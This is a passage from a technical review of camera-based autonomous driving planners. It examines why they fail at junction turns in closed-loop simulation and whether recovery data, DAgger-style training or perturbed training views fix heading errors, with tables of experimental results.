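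These views are easier than they sound. In about half of them, the car is already turning, so the planner only has to continue the motion. When the turn is just beginning, a plan that goes straight usually stays on the road for all four seconds. In one view, the driver turned right by 50 degrees, but a version of py123d_garage without route information planned to go almost straight. It still scored 0.95, compared with 0.98 for the version that turned.

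Compounding error explains only part of the gap. Five of the planners have a home simulator, which their developers used for training or for published results. They complete an average of 64% of the turns there and 36% on the other two simulators, so unfamiliar images and cameras may account for some failures. On Odyssey, many drives by the released planners also end before the car reaches the turn, which counts as a failure. Lao Siji reaches nearly every junction, which accounts for most of its lead. On the 46 turns that all seven planners reached, it completes 47% and py123d_garage completes 57%, but 46 turns are too few to establish a difference.

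Some planners never begin the commanded turn. In 136 of its 200 failed HUGSIM drives, WA-JEPA went straight or turned the wrong way. When Gao and colleagues switched its command from left to right at T-junctions, the end of its plan moved by less than one degree. It had learned to follow the road in the images, which was enough on NAVSIM. A planner that ignores its command can fail even from a perfect start, so these drives provide little information about recovery.

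Other traffic causes few of the failures. Across the six released planners, about a tenth of the failed turns end in an at-fault collision with another vehicle, while 38% to 48% end with the car leaving the road. The pattern is similar in whole drives in AlpaSim. For five planners without closed-loop training, *Lao Siji* attributes 52% to 68% of the zero scores to leaving the road or the route, and 15% to 25% to hitting something in front.

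Most of the planners do much better on straight roads than on turns. Lao Siji, py123d_garage, WA-JEPA and DrivoR complete 33% to 56% of turns on Odyssey, but 87% to 91% of straight stretches about as long as a typical turn. UniAD and AutoVLA complete only 54% and 67% of the straight stretches.

### When one start passes and another fails

On HUGSIM, each planner drove every turn from eight starts. One was on the recorded route, 25 metres before the junction. Six changed that start by half a metre, three degrees or one metre per second in either direction. The eighth was 40 metres before the junction. Most planners passed from some starts and failed from others on 23% to 41% of the turns. AutoVLA did so on 69%.

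The offsets don't explain the failures. The heading and speed offsets had largely disappeared by 10 metres before the junction. Most planners had also removed at least half of the sideways offset by the time they entered the junction, though AutoVLA still had two-thirds left. Averaged over the planners, none of the offset starts had a pass rate clearly different from that of the start without an offset. The planners therefore recovered well on the approach, but the conditions were mild because the cars usually began at no more than about 3 metres per second. At that speed, a three-degree heading error moves a car sideways by only 16 centimetres per second.

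Gao and colleagues then compared pairs of passing and failing drives through the same turn. Ten metres before the junction, four in five starts had headings within two degrees of those that passed, but two in five of these went on to fail. Up to the entry, the failing drive had the larger heading error in 42% to 63% of pairs, close to chance. Five metres past the entry, it had the larger error in 82%.

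The comparison shows where the drives diverge, but not why. A car about to leave the road is already pointing the wrong way, so the heading error could be an early sign of the failure rather than its cause. Cars that passed were also off the human path at the entry, typically by 27 to 65 centimetres and two to six degrees.

Sideways position at the entry did matter for two planners. UniAD's failing starts were further from the human path than its passing ones in about 80% of comparisons, and Lao Siji's were in 74%; chance would give 50%. DrivoR showed the opposite pattern, but its result comes from only ten turns.

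### Turning the car

To test for a cause, Gao and colleagues changed the car's heading or position on turns that a planner normally completes. Running the same procedure without the change reproduced the original drive exactly, so any new failure came from the change. They tested py123d_garage and Lao Siji in AlpaSim, and WA-JEPA on HUGSIM turns that it completes from all eight starts.

Each cell in the next table gives the number of failures and the number of runs. "Inside" means towards the inner side of the bend.

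| Change at or in the junction | py123d_garage | Lao Siji | WA-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of 5 cm | 0 of 34 | 1 of 54 | 0 of 88 |
| Rotation of 2° inside | 1 of 17 | 1 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
| Rotation of 4° inside | 3 of 17 | 5 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
| Rotation of 6° inside | 4 of 17 | 6 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
| Rotation of 4° outside | 0 of 17 | 0 of 26 | 14 of 44 |
| Wrong plan held for 0.5 s, inside | 6 of 16 | 11 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
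| Wrong plan held for 0.5 s, outside | 1 of 17 | 3 of 27 | 9 of 44 |

A four-degree rotation in the harmful direction makes each planner fail between a fifth and a third of the turns, while the small shift has almost no effect. For the last two rows, the car followed a plan whose target point two seconds ahead was 1.8 metres too far to one side. This disturbance is more natural because the car reaches its new heading by driving. When py123d_garage and Lao Siji regained control after the inward version, none of their first new plans steered back.

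When the images show that the car has turned a little, WA-JEPA's plan turns in the same direction by more than the car did, which is probably why it fails on the outside. In the simple model of compounding error, this response is like a value of $a$ above 1, because it enlarges the error.

These counts are small. Even if the turns are independent, three failures in 17 are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 4% to 43%. Many HUGSIM turns share a junction, so WA-JEPA's 44 turns provide less evidence than turns at 44 separate junctions would. Gao and colleagues preregistered the rotation experiment with a criterion based on the inward rotation. By that criterion, heading error counts as a cause of failure for Lao Siji but not for WA-JEPA. WA-JEPA's 14 failures after the outward rotation are therefore more a reason to run a new test than confirmation that heading error causes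 it to fail.

### Turning the plan

The reverse experiment used turns that the planners normally fail. Before each plan reached the controller, Gao and colleagues rotated it to cancel the car's heading error relative to the human path. The typical correction was 0.7 degrees per plan in AlpaSim and 1.8 degrees in Odyssey. As a control, they applied rotations of the same size in random directions.

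| Failed turns | Heading corrected | Heading and position corrected | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| py123d_garage, AlpaSim | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Lao Siji, AlpaSim | 9 of 19 | 9 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Three planners, Odyssey | 20 of 42 | 17 of 42 | 1 of 42 |

The correct rotation rescued 36 of 71 failed turns, while random directions rescued 3. Also correcting the sideways position rescued no more turns. The Odyssey group contains 14 turns each for py123d_garage, WA-JEPA and Lao Siji, and every one of these turns failed because the car ran wide.

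The result shows that small corrections would have been enough in about half the cases. It doesn't show that a heading error started each failure, because steering the car towards the human path could also make up for a misjudged kerb or a late turn. No planner has the human path when it drives, so this correction is only useful for diagnosing the problem.

Gao and colleagues tested several other explanations on small sets of turns. Giving the command earlier rescued 2 of 20 failed turns for DrivoR and none of 19 for UniAD. Replanning more often rescued no more turns than a control did. At the human driver's positions in 14 turns, py123d_garage made wrong plans in 4 of 182 cases with real images and 5 of 182 with rendered ones. Poor rendering is therefore an unlikely cause at those positions, but the test didn't cover positions the car reached after drifting. Entry speed remains a possible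 cause, since capping it at the human driver's speed rescued 5 of 17 failed Odyssey turns for Lao Siji.

### Heading, position and the controller

The experiment tests position much less severely than heading. A car pointing four degrees off its line is 5 centimetres to the side after 72 centimetres of driving, and 70 centimetres after 10 metres. A fair comparison would have shifted the car by tens of centimetres, and Navhard uses shifts of up to two metres. The results show that heading errors of a few degrees can be harmful, but they don't show that position errors are harmless.

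Results also depend on the controller. Odyssey's controller follows the first second of the plan, while AlpaSim's follows the part between one and two seconds ahead. Gao and colleagues put a controller of the AlpaSim kind into Odyssey and repeated 12 turns that Lao Siji had completed without incident:

| Start of the turn | Odyssey controller | AlpaSim-type controller |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
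| Rotated 4° outside | 5 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Rotated 4° inside | 7 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

With the new controller, the car cut corners, so an outward rotation helped it and an inward one hurt it. Which direction is harmful therefore depends on the combination of planner and controller.

The Odyssey controller carried out about 8% of a planned correction each half second, and the other controller 22%. If every plan asks for a full correction and these shares stay constant, the Odyssey controller removes 29% of an error in two seconds and the other removes 63%. Even with the right recovery plan, the car could therefore respond too slowly and hit the kerb.

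### Would Navhard reveal these errors?

Gao and colleagues criticise NAVSIM for testing planners only in or near states that the human driver reached. They argue that imitation learning already trains on these states, so high scores there provide little evidence about closed-loop driving. Even in NAVSIM's second version, a planner never receives a view that its own plan produced.

This criticism is too strong for Navhard's Stage 2. Stage 2 offsets the car sideways by up to two metres, four times the largest offset in the HUGSIM turns, and recordings of ordinary driving contain few positions that far to the side on the same stretch of road. Cao and colleagues also chose an endpoint weighting that makes the score depend on errors in the planner's own first plan.

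The criticism is stronger for heading, which the weighting ignores. If a planner leaves a turn pointing four degrees too far right, nothing selects a start with that error. The lane-keeping and driving-direction checks also don't apply at junctions, so a planner that fails to straighten out there loses safety points only if its plan leaves the road, runs a red light, causes a collision or comes too close to one.

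A test with single plans could still detect the fault without letting the car drive on. After the half-second disturbance, the first new plans from py123d_garage and Lao Siji already failed to steer back, so a rendered start inside the junction with the same heading error should expose it. Scoring the plan by whether it reduces the heading error would reveal the fault even if the four seconds ended safely.

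This study's NAVSIM turn results come from navtest, not Navhard. The gap between them and the closed-loop results is therefore evidence against relying on navtest, but it doesn't show how well Navhard would predict the same failures.

### Recovery tests on real vehicles

Few published tests start a full-size car off its line. Amini, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2020) ran an early one, described in *Learning Robust Control Policies for End-to-End Autonomous Driving From Data-Driven Simulation*, with a Toyota Prius on a rural test track that had no clear lanes or road edges. They started the car too far to one side or at an angle to the road, at 15 places. The planner controlled only the steering and had to bring the car back to the lane centre within five seconds. The car drove at a constant 20 kilometres per hour, so it had about 28 metres to recover.

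Amini and colleagues compared a planner trained by trial and error in their simulator, VISTA, with one that imitated human drivers and had also trained on artificially shifted views. The VISTA planner recovered more than twice as often on average, but its advantage was only about 30% when the car started shifted to the side. All the planners recovered better from shifts than from rotations. They explain that a rotated car needs sharper steering and leaves less room for mistakes. This fits the later results from junctions, although the track had no traffic and the planners were much simpler than today's.

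Engineers at NVIDIA had run into the heading problem some years earlier. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small wheeled robot that followed a path for a few tens of metres and then drifted off. The engineers suspected that its network could recover from sideways shifts but not from rotations. When they added rotated images to the training data, the robot stayed on the path. *End-to-end Multi-Modal Multi-Task Vehicle Control for Self-Driving Cars with Visual Perception* (2018) describes real cars that drifted away unless their training data included artificial examples of recovery. Both papers are useful as engineering experience, but neither measures how often a vehicle recovered from a given offset.

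Later road tests mostly measured things other than recovery from displaced starts. In *Learning Interactive Driving Policies via Data-driven Simulation* (Wang, Amini and colleagues, 2021), a full-size Lexus overtook another car on a test track. The researchers recorded how often the safety driver intervened and how far the car strayed from the lane centre, but they didn't start the car from a set of displaced positions.

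Comma.ai, which makes the driver-assistance system openpilot, has used simulation to test lane-centring from small offsets. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes 24 such tests on straight and curved roads in the MetaDrive simulator. To pass, the planner had to settle in a lane position that a human driver would choose.

| Training | Lane-centring tests passed | Lane changes completed | Average error on recorded drives |
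|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives only | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 0.361 |
| Driving in a simulator made from shifted images | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 | 0.369 |
| Driving in a simulator that generates video | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 | 0.394 |

The planner that failed most of the tests had the lowest error on recorded drives, so anyone choosing by open-loop error would have picked the wrong planner.

The two planners that passed the lane-centring tests then steered real cars for about two months, on more than 87,000 trips by 500 users. The video-trained planner was active for 52% of the distance, and the other for 48%. Goff and colleagues take this as evidence that both give useful assistance on real roads. These figures don't measure recovery, because drivers chose when to switch the system on and could take over at any time. A separate system controlled the speed. The planner trained only on recorded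 drives wasn't part of the field comparison.

In their skid experiment, Ilie and colleagues counted recoveries on a physical vehicle in 179 runs from three starting states. However, the vehicle was a small-scale car, and its controller didn't have to work out from camera images that a correction was needed.

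## Can a planner be trained to correct its own errors?

Training can teach a planner to recover from the errors it practises on, but that doesn't always help with the errors it makes by itself. Gao and colleagues trained a planner on situations it had driven into, and it succeeded more often on ordinary turns. When they trained the same planner further on artificial pushes, it learned to undo them but completed no more ordinary turns.

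Two methods supply examples of a car that has left its intended path, since recordings of good driving contain few of them. In the first, the planner drives and an expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action. In the second, an engineer moves the car off the human driver's path and adds a demonstration of how to return, known as recovery data. Camera-based driving has used recovery data for longer than it has used expert labeling of the planner's own driving.

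### Moving the car and showing the way back

In 2016, NVIDIA engineers trained the steering network PilotNet on recovery data. Their training car carried extra cameras to the left and right of the centre. An image from the left camera looks like the view from a car that has drifted left, so they paired it with a command to steer back to the right. ChauffeurNet, a planner that Waymo researchers described in 2018, used a drawn overhead view instead of camera images. The researchers could therefore shift the car in a recorded drive, redraw the view and fit a smooth path from the new position back to the recorded path.

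Both methods alter a recording after the drive. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, disturbed the expert during the demonstration instead. They added random noise to the expert's commands, so the expert had to keep correcting. The noise should resemble the errors that the trained planner will make, and DART estimates these in rounds:

1. The expert gives demonstrations with some initial noise.
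2. A planner trains on them.
3. The algorithm compares the planner's action $\hat\pi(s_t)$ with the expert's action $\pi^*(s_t)$ at each of the $T$ steps and averages the result over the demonstrations:

$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\big)\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\big)^{\top}$$

4. The algorithm scales $\hat\Sigma$ to an estimate of the final planner's error, and the next demonstrations use noise with that covariance.

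If the planner's steering is typically half a degree off and its braking is right, the method puts nearly all the noise into the steering. Laskey and colleagues tested the method with four people who taught a real robot to reach an object in a cluttered space. On average, the robot performed 62% better than with plain behaviour cloning.

A planner's errors can build up in one direction, while random noise mostly cancels out. Suppose a planner drifts 2 centimetres to the left at every step, ten times a second, without correction. After four seconds the car is 80 centimetres off its line. If each 2-centimetre error goes left or right at random, the car is typically only 13 centimetres off. Noise that matches the size of the planner's error at each step can therefore leave the car much closer to its path than the planner's own errors would.

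### Asking an expert about the planner's own drives

DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) avoids this problem by letting the planner make its own errors. Ross and colleagues introduced it in 2011, and it works as follows:

1. The expert drives, and a first planner trains on the recordings.
2. The planner drives. For every state it reaches, the expert gives the action that would have been right there.
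3. These examples join all the earlier ones, and a new planner trains on the whole collection.
4. After $N$ rounds, the engineer keeps the planner that does best in validation.

In the early rounds, the expert may control the car for some of the steps, because a poor first planner would otherwise fill the dataset with states that a better planner never reaches.

The guarantee for DAgger takes only a few steps. Let $\ell_i(\pi)$ be the error rate of planner $\pi$ in the states that the planner of round $i$, $\pi_i$, reached. Each new planner is the best fit to everything collected so far. For suitable training losses, it follows that

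$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi_i) \;\le\; \min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi) + \gamma_N$$

The left side is the average error rate of the planners in the states they reached themselves, which behaviour cloning leaves uncontrolled. The first term on the right, called $\varepsilon_N$, is the error rate of the best single planner over the whole collection. The remainder $\gamma_N$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$. At least one planner in the sequence is no worse than the average, so its error rate in its own states is at most $\varepsilon_N + \gamma_N$. Putting this into the recoverability bound gives, after a number of rounds proportional to $uT$ (up to logarithmic factors),

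$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\varepsilon_N + \text{constant}$$

where $u$ is again the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert then takes over. The cost grows in proportion to the length of the drive, not to its square as in the bound for behaviour cloning.

The guarantee offers no advantage if the expert can't recover from the planner's mistakes. $\varepsilon_N$ is small only if one planner can copy the expert in all the collected states, which is hard for a camera-based planner if the expert knows things that the images don't show. The proof also assumes a strongly convex training loss, which neural networks don't have. For a one-minute drive with $T = 600$ and $u = 10$, $uT$ is 6,000 rounds, while engineers typically run a handful.

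Laskey and colleagues also raise practical objections. People find it tedious to label someone else's driving, each round requires retraining, and a half-trained planner can be dangerous. In their simulated walking task, the policies that DAgger ran during training earned 80% less reward than the expert, while DART's noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5%. Simulators remove the danger, and a program with access to the true map can provide the labels instead of a person.

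### Committing to a plan or adding noise

Repeated rounds may not always be necessary. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* analyses two simpler changes that can stop errors from growing exponentially. Which one works depends on whether the system is stable without feedback, meaning that the effect of a disturbance fades without any correction.

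If the system is stable in this sense, action chunking is enough to keep errors from compounding. The planner commits to several actions at a time and carries them out without using new observations. Suppose the system by itself shrinks an error by 10% per step, but each new decision doubles the error because the planner misreacts to it. A planner that decides at every step multiplies the error by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 each time. If it decides every ten steps, the factor per decision is $0.9^{10} \times 2 \approx 0.7$, so the error shrinks. Seven steps would be enough. In general, the required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of how strongly the planner can misreact. With chunks of that length, the error over a long drive stays within a fixed multiple of the training error.

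To benefit from chunking, the planner has to carry out the whole chunk of actions it predicts. In experiments with a simulated robot arm, predicting many actions but using only the first gave little benefit, while carrying out slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply. A low-level controller kept the arm stable. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a controller, chunking severely hurt performance.

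A car is closer to the second case. Its sideways offset doesn't fade by itself, so waiting longer before the next decision doesn't help. In an experiment that resembles chunking, Gao and colleagues rotated the car by four degrees at the entry to a junction, then withheld the planner's new plans for up to a second. Meanwhile, the car followed its earlier path, which was rotated with it. Inside junctions, where the new plans corrected little anyway, the delay caused almost no failures and prevented a few. On straight roads, it made Lao Siji fail up to 4 of 21 drives.

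For systems that are not stable by themselves, the training data have to change. The theory supports a simple form of noise injection, in which half the demonstrations are clean and the other half have random noise of size $\sigma$ added to the expert's actions. If the expert keeps the system stable and everything responds smoothly, then

$$\text{error when driving} \;\lesssim\; \frac{T}{\sigma^2} \times \text{error on the mixed training data}$$

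with both errors squared and with a constant that depends on the system. The growth is linear in $T$ instead of exponential. The noise works because it enters through the same controls as the planner's errors, so it pushes the system furthest in the directions where those errors would grow most.

The training labels have to be the expert's original commands, without the added noise. If the expert steers 2 degrees and the noise makes it 3, the recorded label should be 2. On HalfCheetah, training on the noisy commands failed catastrophically. Demonstrations without noise are also necessary, because noise shifts the average path away from the expert's normal one.

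With these precautions, noise injection matched DAgger and DART on HalfCheetah after a single round of data collection. The paper concludes that a planner can perform almost as well as the expert without repeated expert feedback. But its learner receives the exact state of the system, so it can't make some mistakes that a camera-based driving planner can, such as confusing a kerb with a shadow or relying on a misleading route.

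### What perturbed training views add on Navhard

Recovery data raise Navhard scores. In *RAP*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2025) shifted recorded drives sideways and along the road, added random noise and drew the scene from the new positions. The drawings take little computation to produce and show lane lines, coloured boxes for vehicles and a black background. The team also trained the network to process real photographs much as it processes the drawings.

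They then trained one version of the planner on 85,000 real samples and another on the same samples plus 8,500 perturbed ones. Both scored 92.5 on the first version of NAVSIM, which has no perturbed starts. On Navhard, adding the perturbed samples raised the score from 32.5 to 36.9. This 4.4-point gain is larger than the roughly 2.3-point margin of error that Jain and colleagues found for their own comparison on Navhard. The result is only a combined score, so it doesn't show how much each of the two stages contributed to the gain.

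Tian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SIMSCALE*, worked on a larger scale with realistic images. They started from about 100,000 real scenes and moved the car to new positions four seconds later while the simulated traffic reacted to it. They rendered the views from there by Gaussian splatting and compared three kinds of training label:

- **Return to the human path:** the human trajectory, taken from a large collection, that best fits the car's starting motion and ends where the recorded driver was four seconds later.
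- **Planner:** the path that PDM-Closed chooses with the true map and object positions.
- **Scores only:** no path at all, just the EPDMS subscores of many candidate plans. This works only for planners such as GTRS-Dense that choose from a fixed set.

The table gives the scores with each label. The GTRS-Dense rows are for the smaller of its two image networks.

| Planner | Label for the added views | Navhard | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 2 lane keeping | navtest |
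|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | no added views | 24.4 | 61.3 | 39.2 | 47.9 | 81.5 |
| LTF | return to human path | 29.8 | 60.7 | 46.3 | 53.8 | 83.6 |
| LTF | planner | 30.2 | 66.3 | 44.8 | 58.3 | 84.4 |
| DiffusionDrive | no added views | 27.5 | 66.7 | 40.5 | 46.4 | 84.2 |
| DiffusionDrive | return to human path | 30.4 | 69.4 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 85.4 |
| DiffusionDrive | planner | 32.6 | 67.5 | 46.8 | 60.8 | 85.9 |
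| GTRS-Dense | no added views | 38.3 | 67.1 | 55.8 | 55.7 | 82.3 |
| GTRS-Dense | return to human path | 43.0 | 69.8 | 59.3 | 58.1 | 83.4 |
| GTRS-Dense | planner | 46.1 | 70.8 | 63.9 | 58.9 | 84.0 |
| GTRS-Dense | scores only | 46.9 | 72.4 | 63.4 | 56.2 | 84.6 |

All three planners score higher on Navhard when trained with labels from PDM-Closed than with labels that return to the human path, though LTF does slightly better in Stage 2 with the return labels. Tian and colleagues explain that all return paths for a scene lead to the same endpoint, so more of them add little variety. PDM-Closed may instead continue in another lane position or at another speed. It also found acceptable paths more often, which gave 237,000 training scenes, compared with 147,000 for the return labels. The extra scenes may explain part of its lead, but the scores with return labels also levelled off earlier as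 the data grew.

Training with PDM-Closed's labels improves lane keeping by 10 to 14 points for LTF and DiffusionDrive. GTRS-Dense trained with scores only has the highest total in the table, but its lane keeping improves by only half a point. Its Stage 2 progress rises from 55.9 to 80.2, which adds about 7.6 points to the score of a plan that passes every other check. Much of its gain therefore probably comes from driving further rather than from returning to the lane.

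Planners also learn their teacher's faults. PDM-Closed often changes its plan abruptly, and DiffusionDrive's extended comfort in Stage 2 falls from 72.8 to 31.9 after training on PDM-Closed's labels.

### Better recovery or familiar images?

The training views in SIMSCALE closely resemble Navhard's test views. Both use the same range and spacing of sideways offsets, the same heading limit, the same image-quality threshold and the same model of reacting traffic. The planners practise on the same types of start and image that they meet in the test, although the streets come from separate training recordings and not from the test scenes.

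Practice on the same type of start is legitimate, since the test is meant to measure recovery from such starts. A planner may also score higher because it has become used to rendered images, which is less useful because a real car never receives them. For LTF, this second gain is probably small, because rendering alone had hardly lowered its score when it trained only on real images.

RAP's gain is further evidence that images aren't the main reason, because its simple drawings look nothing like Navhard's views. The SIMSCALE planners also improved on navtest's real photographs, though only by 1.7 to 2.9 points for the best version of each planner in the table. This gain could come from training on more varied traffic rather than better recovery.

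Tian and colleagues found that training on sharper images led to higher Navhard scores than training on blurry ones. This could be because realism makes the data more useful, as they conclude, or because the sharper images match the test better, since Navhard also leaves out blurry scenes. Training on rendered views from the recorded path, without any offset, would help to separate the two effects. If these views raised the Navhard score almost as much as views with offsets do, the offsets would matter little.

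Neither work shows that perturbed views by themselves improve closed-loop driving. Feng and colleagues tested a small version of their planner on the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive, where it scored 66.4. iPad, a planner with a similar design, scored 65.0. That difference is well within the variation between runs, and the training data for Feng and colleagues' planner also included many unperturbed drawings.

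### From lane keeping to turning

Gao and colleagues built Lao Siji from openpilot's lane-keeping network, which Comma.ai did not design for turns at junctions. They froze the part that processes images and trained the remaining 5% of the network in two stages.

The offline stage used recorded human drives and 69,572 views from positions slightly off the recorded path. Success on the 57 AlpaSim turns rose from 19% to 51%. In the closed-loop stage, which follows the DAgger method, the planner drove through training scenes in five rounds. A program with the true map labelled 273,423 of the states the planner reached, giving each a path back to the lane. The labels covered only the sideways path and left the speed to the planner. After this stage, success on AlpaSim reached 76%.

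The planner also improved in simulators it had not trained in. From the original network to the end of the closed-loop stage, its success rate rose from 11% to 56% on Odyssey and from 3% to 47% on HUGSIM. Collecting the closed-loop data took about 28 hours on one graphics processor, and the final training took about one hour.

Training on the planner's own states accounts for only part of the rise from 51% to 76%, because the closed-loop stage also added a speed-control program, a penalty for plans that leave the road or come too close to others, and more training steps. When Gao and colleagues removed only the labelled states, success fell by 9 to 15 percentage points on each benchmark. Without the speed-control program, the overall AlpaSim score fell, but success on turns did not clearly change.

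On Odyssey, most of the gain from closed-loop training came from reaching the junction more often. In 13% of the turns, the planner from the offline stage never reached the junction. On turns that both versions reached, the closed-loop version was only 2.4 points better, with an interval from −7.6 to 12.9. Practice on states it had reached itself may have taught the planner to stay on its route more than to handle the turn.

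### Why practice on pushes did not carry over

The finished planner still failed a quarter of the AlpaSim turns and about half of the others. Small heading errors inside junctions could cause such failures, so Gao and colleagues tried to teach the planner to correct these errors. In the training scenes, they shifted the car sideways or rotated it near and inside junctions, then labelled each example with a path back over the next 1.5 seconds. They trained the planner for 12,000 more steps with these examples added to the training data. As a control, they trained it for the same number of steps without the new examples.

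| Further training | Pushed AlpaSim turns without incident | Odyssey turns passed | HUGSIM turns passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, no new data | 14 of 27 | 60% | 52% |
| Recovery data | 23 of 27 | 58% | 34% |
| Recovery data with altered routes | 21 of 27 | 62% | 44% |

The planner clearly learned from the recovery data how to undo a push. But in ordinary driving, it did no better than the control on any of the three benchmarks. On HUGSIM, it did worse by 17 percentage points (interval 6 to 27) on the turns where both were scored.

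The planner had learned to rely on its route input, a line that shows where to go. In the training scenes this line was accurate, so following it always led back to the lane. When Gao and colleagues moved the line by 1.75 metres, the planner's path moved by about 67 centimetres (38% of that distance), compared with about 30 centimetres (17%) for the control's path. On Odyssey the line follows the road only roughly and often lies outside the lane at corners. After the extra training, the planner drove cleanly through only two of 12 Odyssey turns that it had driven cleanly before, but through 11 of them when given an accurate line.

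Following the route is another shortcut, like repeating the last action. To remove it, Gao and colleagues shifted the route by up to three metres in two-thirds of the training drives but kept labels that led to the true lane. After this training, the planner followed a false route no more than the control did, and it still recovered from most pushes.

None of the versions trained on altered routes was clearly better at ordinary driving than a control that trained equally long without the new data. Two of these versions, each trained from three different starting networks, passed 8 and 9 percentage points more Odyssey turns than before the extra training. But the control, which trained for 12,000 steps, passed 9 points more than one that trained for 6,000, so the gain came mostly from longer training. Without a control of equal length, the researchers would have credited the gain to the new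 data.

The longer control was run for only one of the three starting networks, so a modest benefit is still possible. For one version, the estimated difference on Odyssey was zero, with an interval from −8 to 9 points. The comparison also doesn't show how well recovery data would work alone, because the planner had already trained on shifted views and on its own states.

There were also only 9,091 states after pushes, about a thirtieth as many as from the planner's own driving. They made up a quarter of each training batch, so the planner saw each one about 42 times on average. This repetition may have made what it learned too specific to those states. But training on more varied pushes with altered routes did not clearly beat the control either.

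Another finding may explain why pushes added so little. Gao and colleagues measured how far the car was from the human path when a planner made its first wrong plan in a failed turn. The median was 23 to 52 centimetres, depending on the benchmark, compared with 81 to 86 centimetres in successful turns. The failures therefore began at ordinary distances from the human path, whereas pushes would supply missing examples from unusually far away.

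### Other planners that learn by driving

In earlier tests by Amini and colleagues and by Goff and colleagues, planners that had practised driving in a simulator recovered better than planners trained on recordings, whether or not the recordings included shifted views. Both results favour training a planner on its own driving, but neither test compared the two kinds of data using the same teacher and the same amount of training.

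Newer methods, three of which Gao and colleagues describe, differ in how far they let the planner stray and in what provides the labels. RoaD (2025) lets the planner drive but guides it towards the recorded human path, then uses the resulting drives as demonstrations. This guidance keeps the human recording useful as a target, but it also stops the planner from making its larger errors. OPTED (2026) is closer to DAgger, in that a teacher trained by trial and error labels the states the planner reaches in AlpaSim.

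DriveZero (2026) uses a similar teacher but applies it only to recorded scenes, and still scores 51.5 on Navhard, more than any of the SIMSCALE planners in the table above. A planner with a strong teacher can therefore score high on Navhard without practicing on its own driving. Gao and colleagues could not test whether that score carries over to turns in closed loop, because no runnable code and weights had been released for any of the three methods when they chose their planners.
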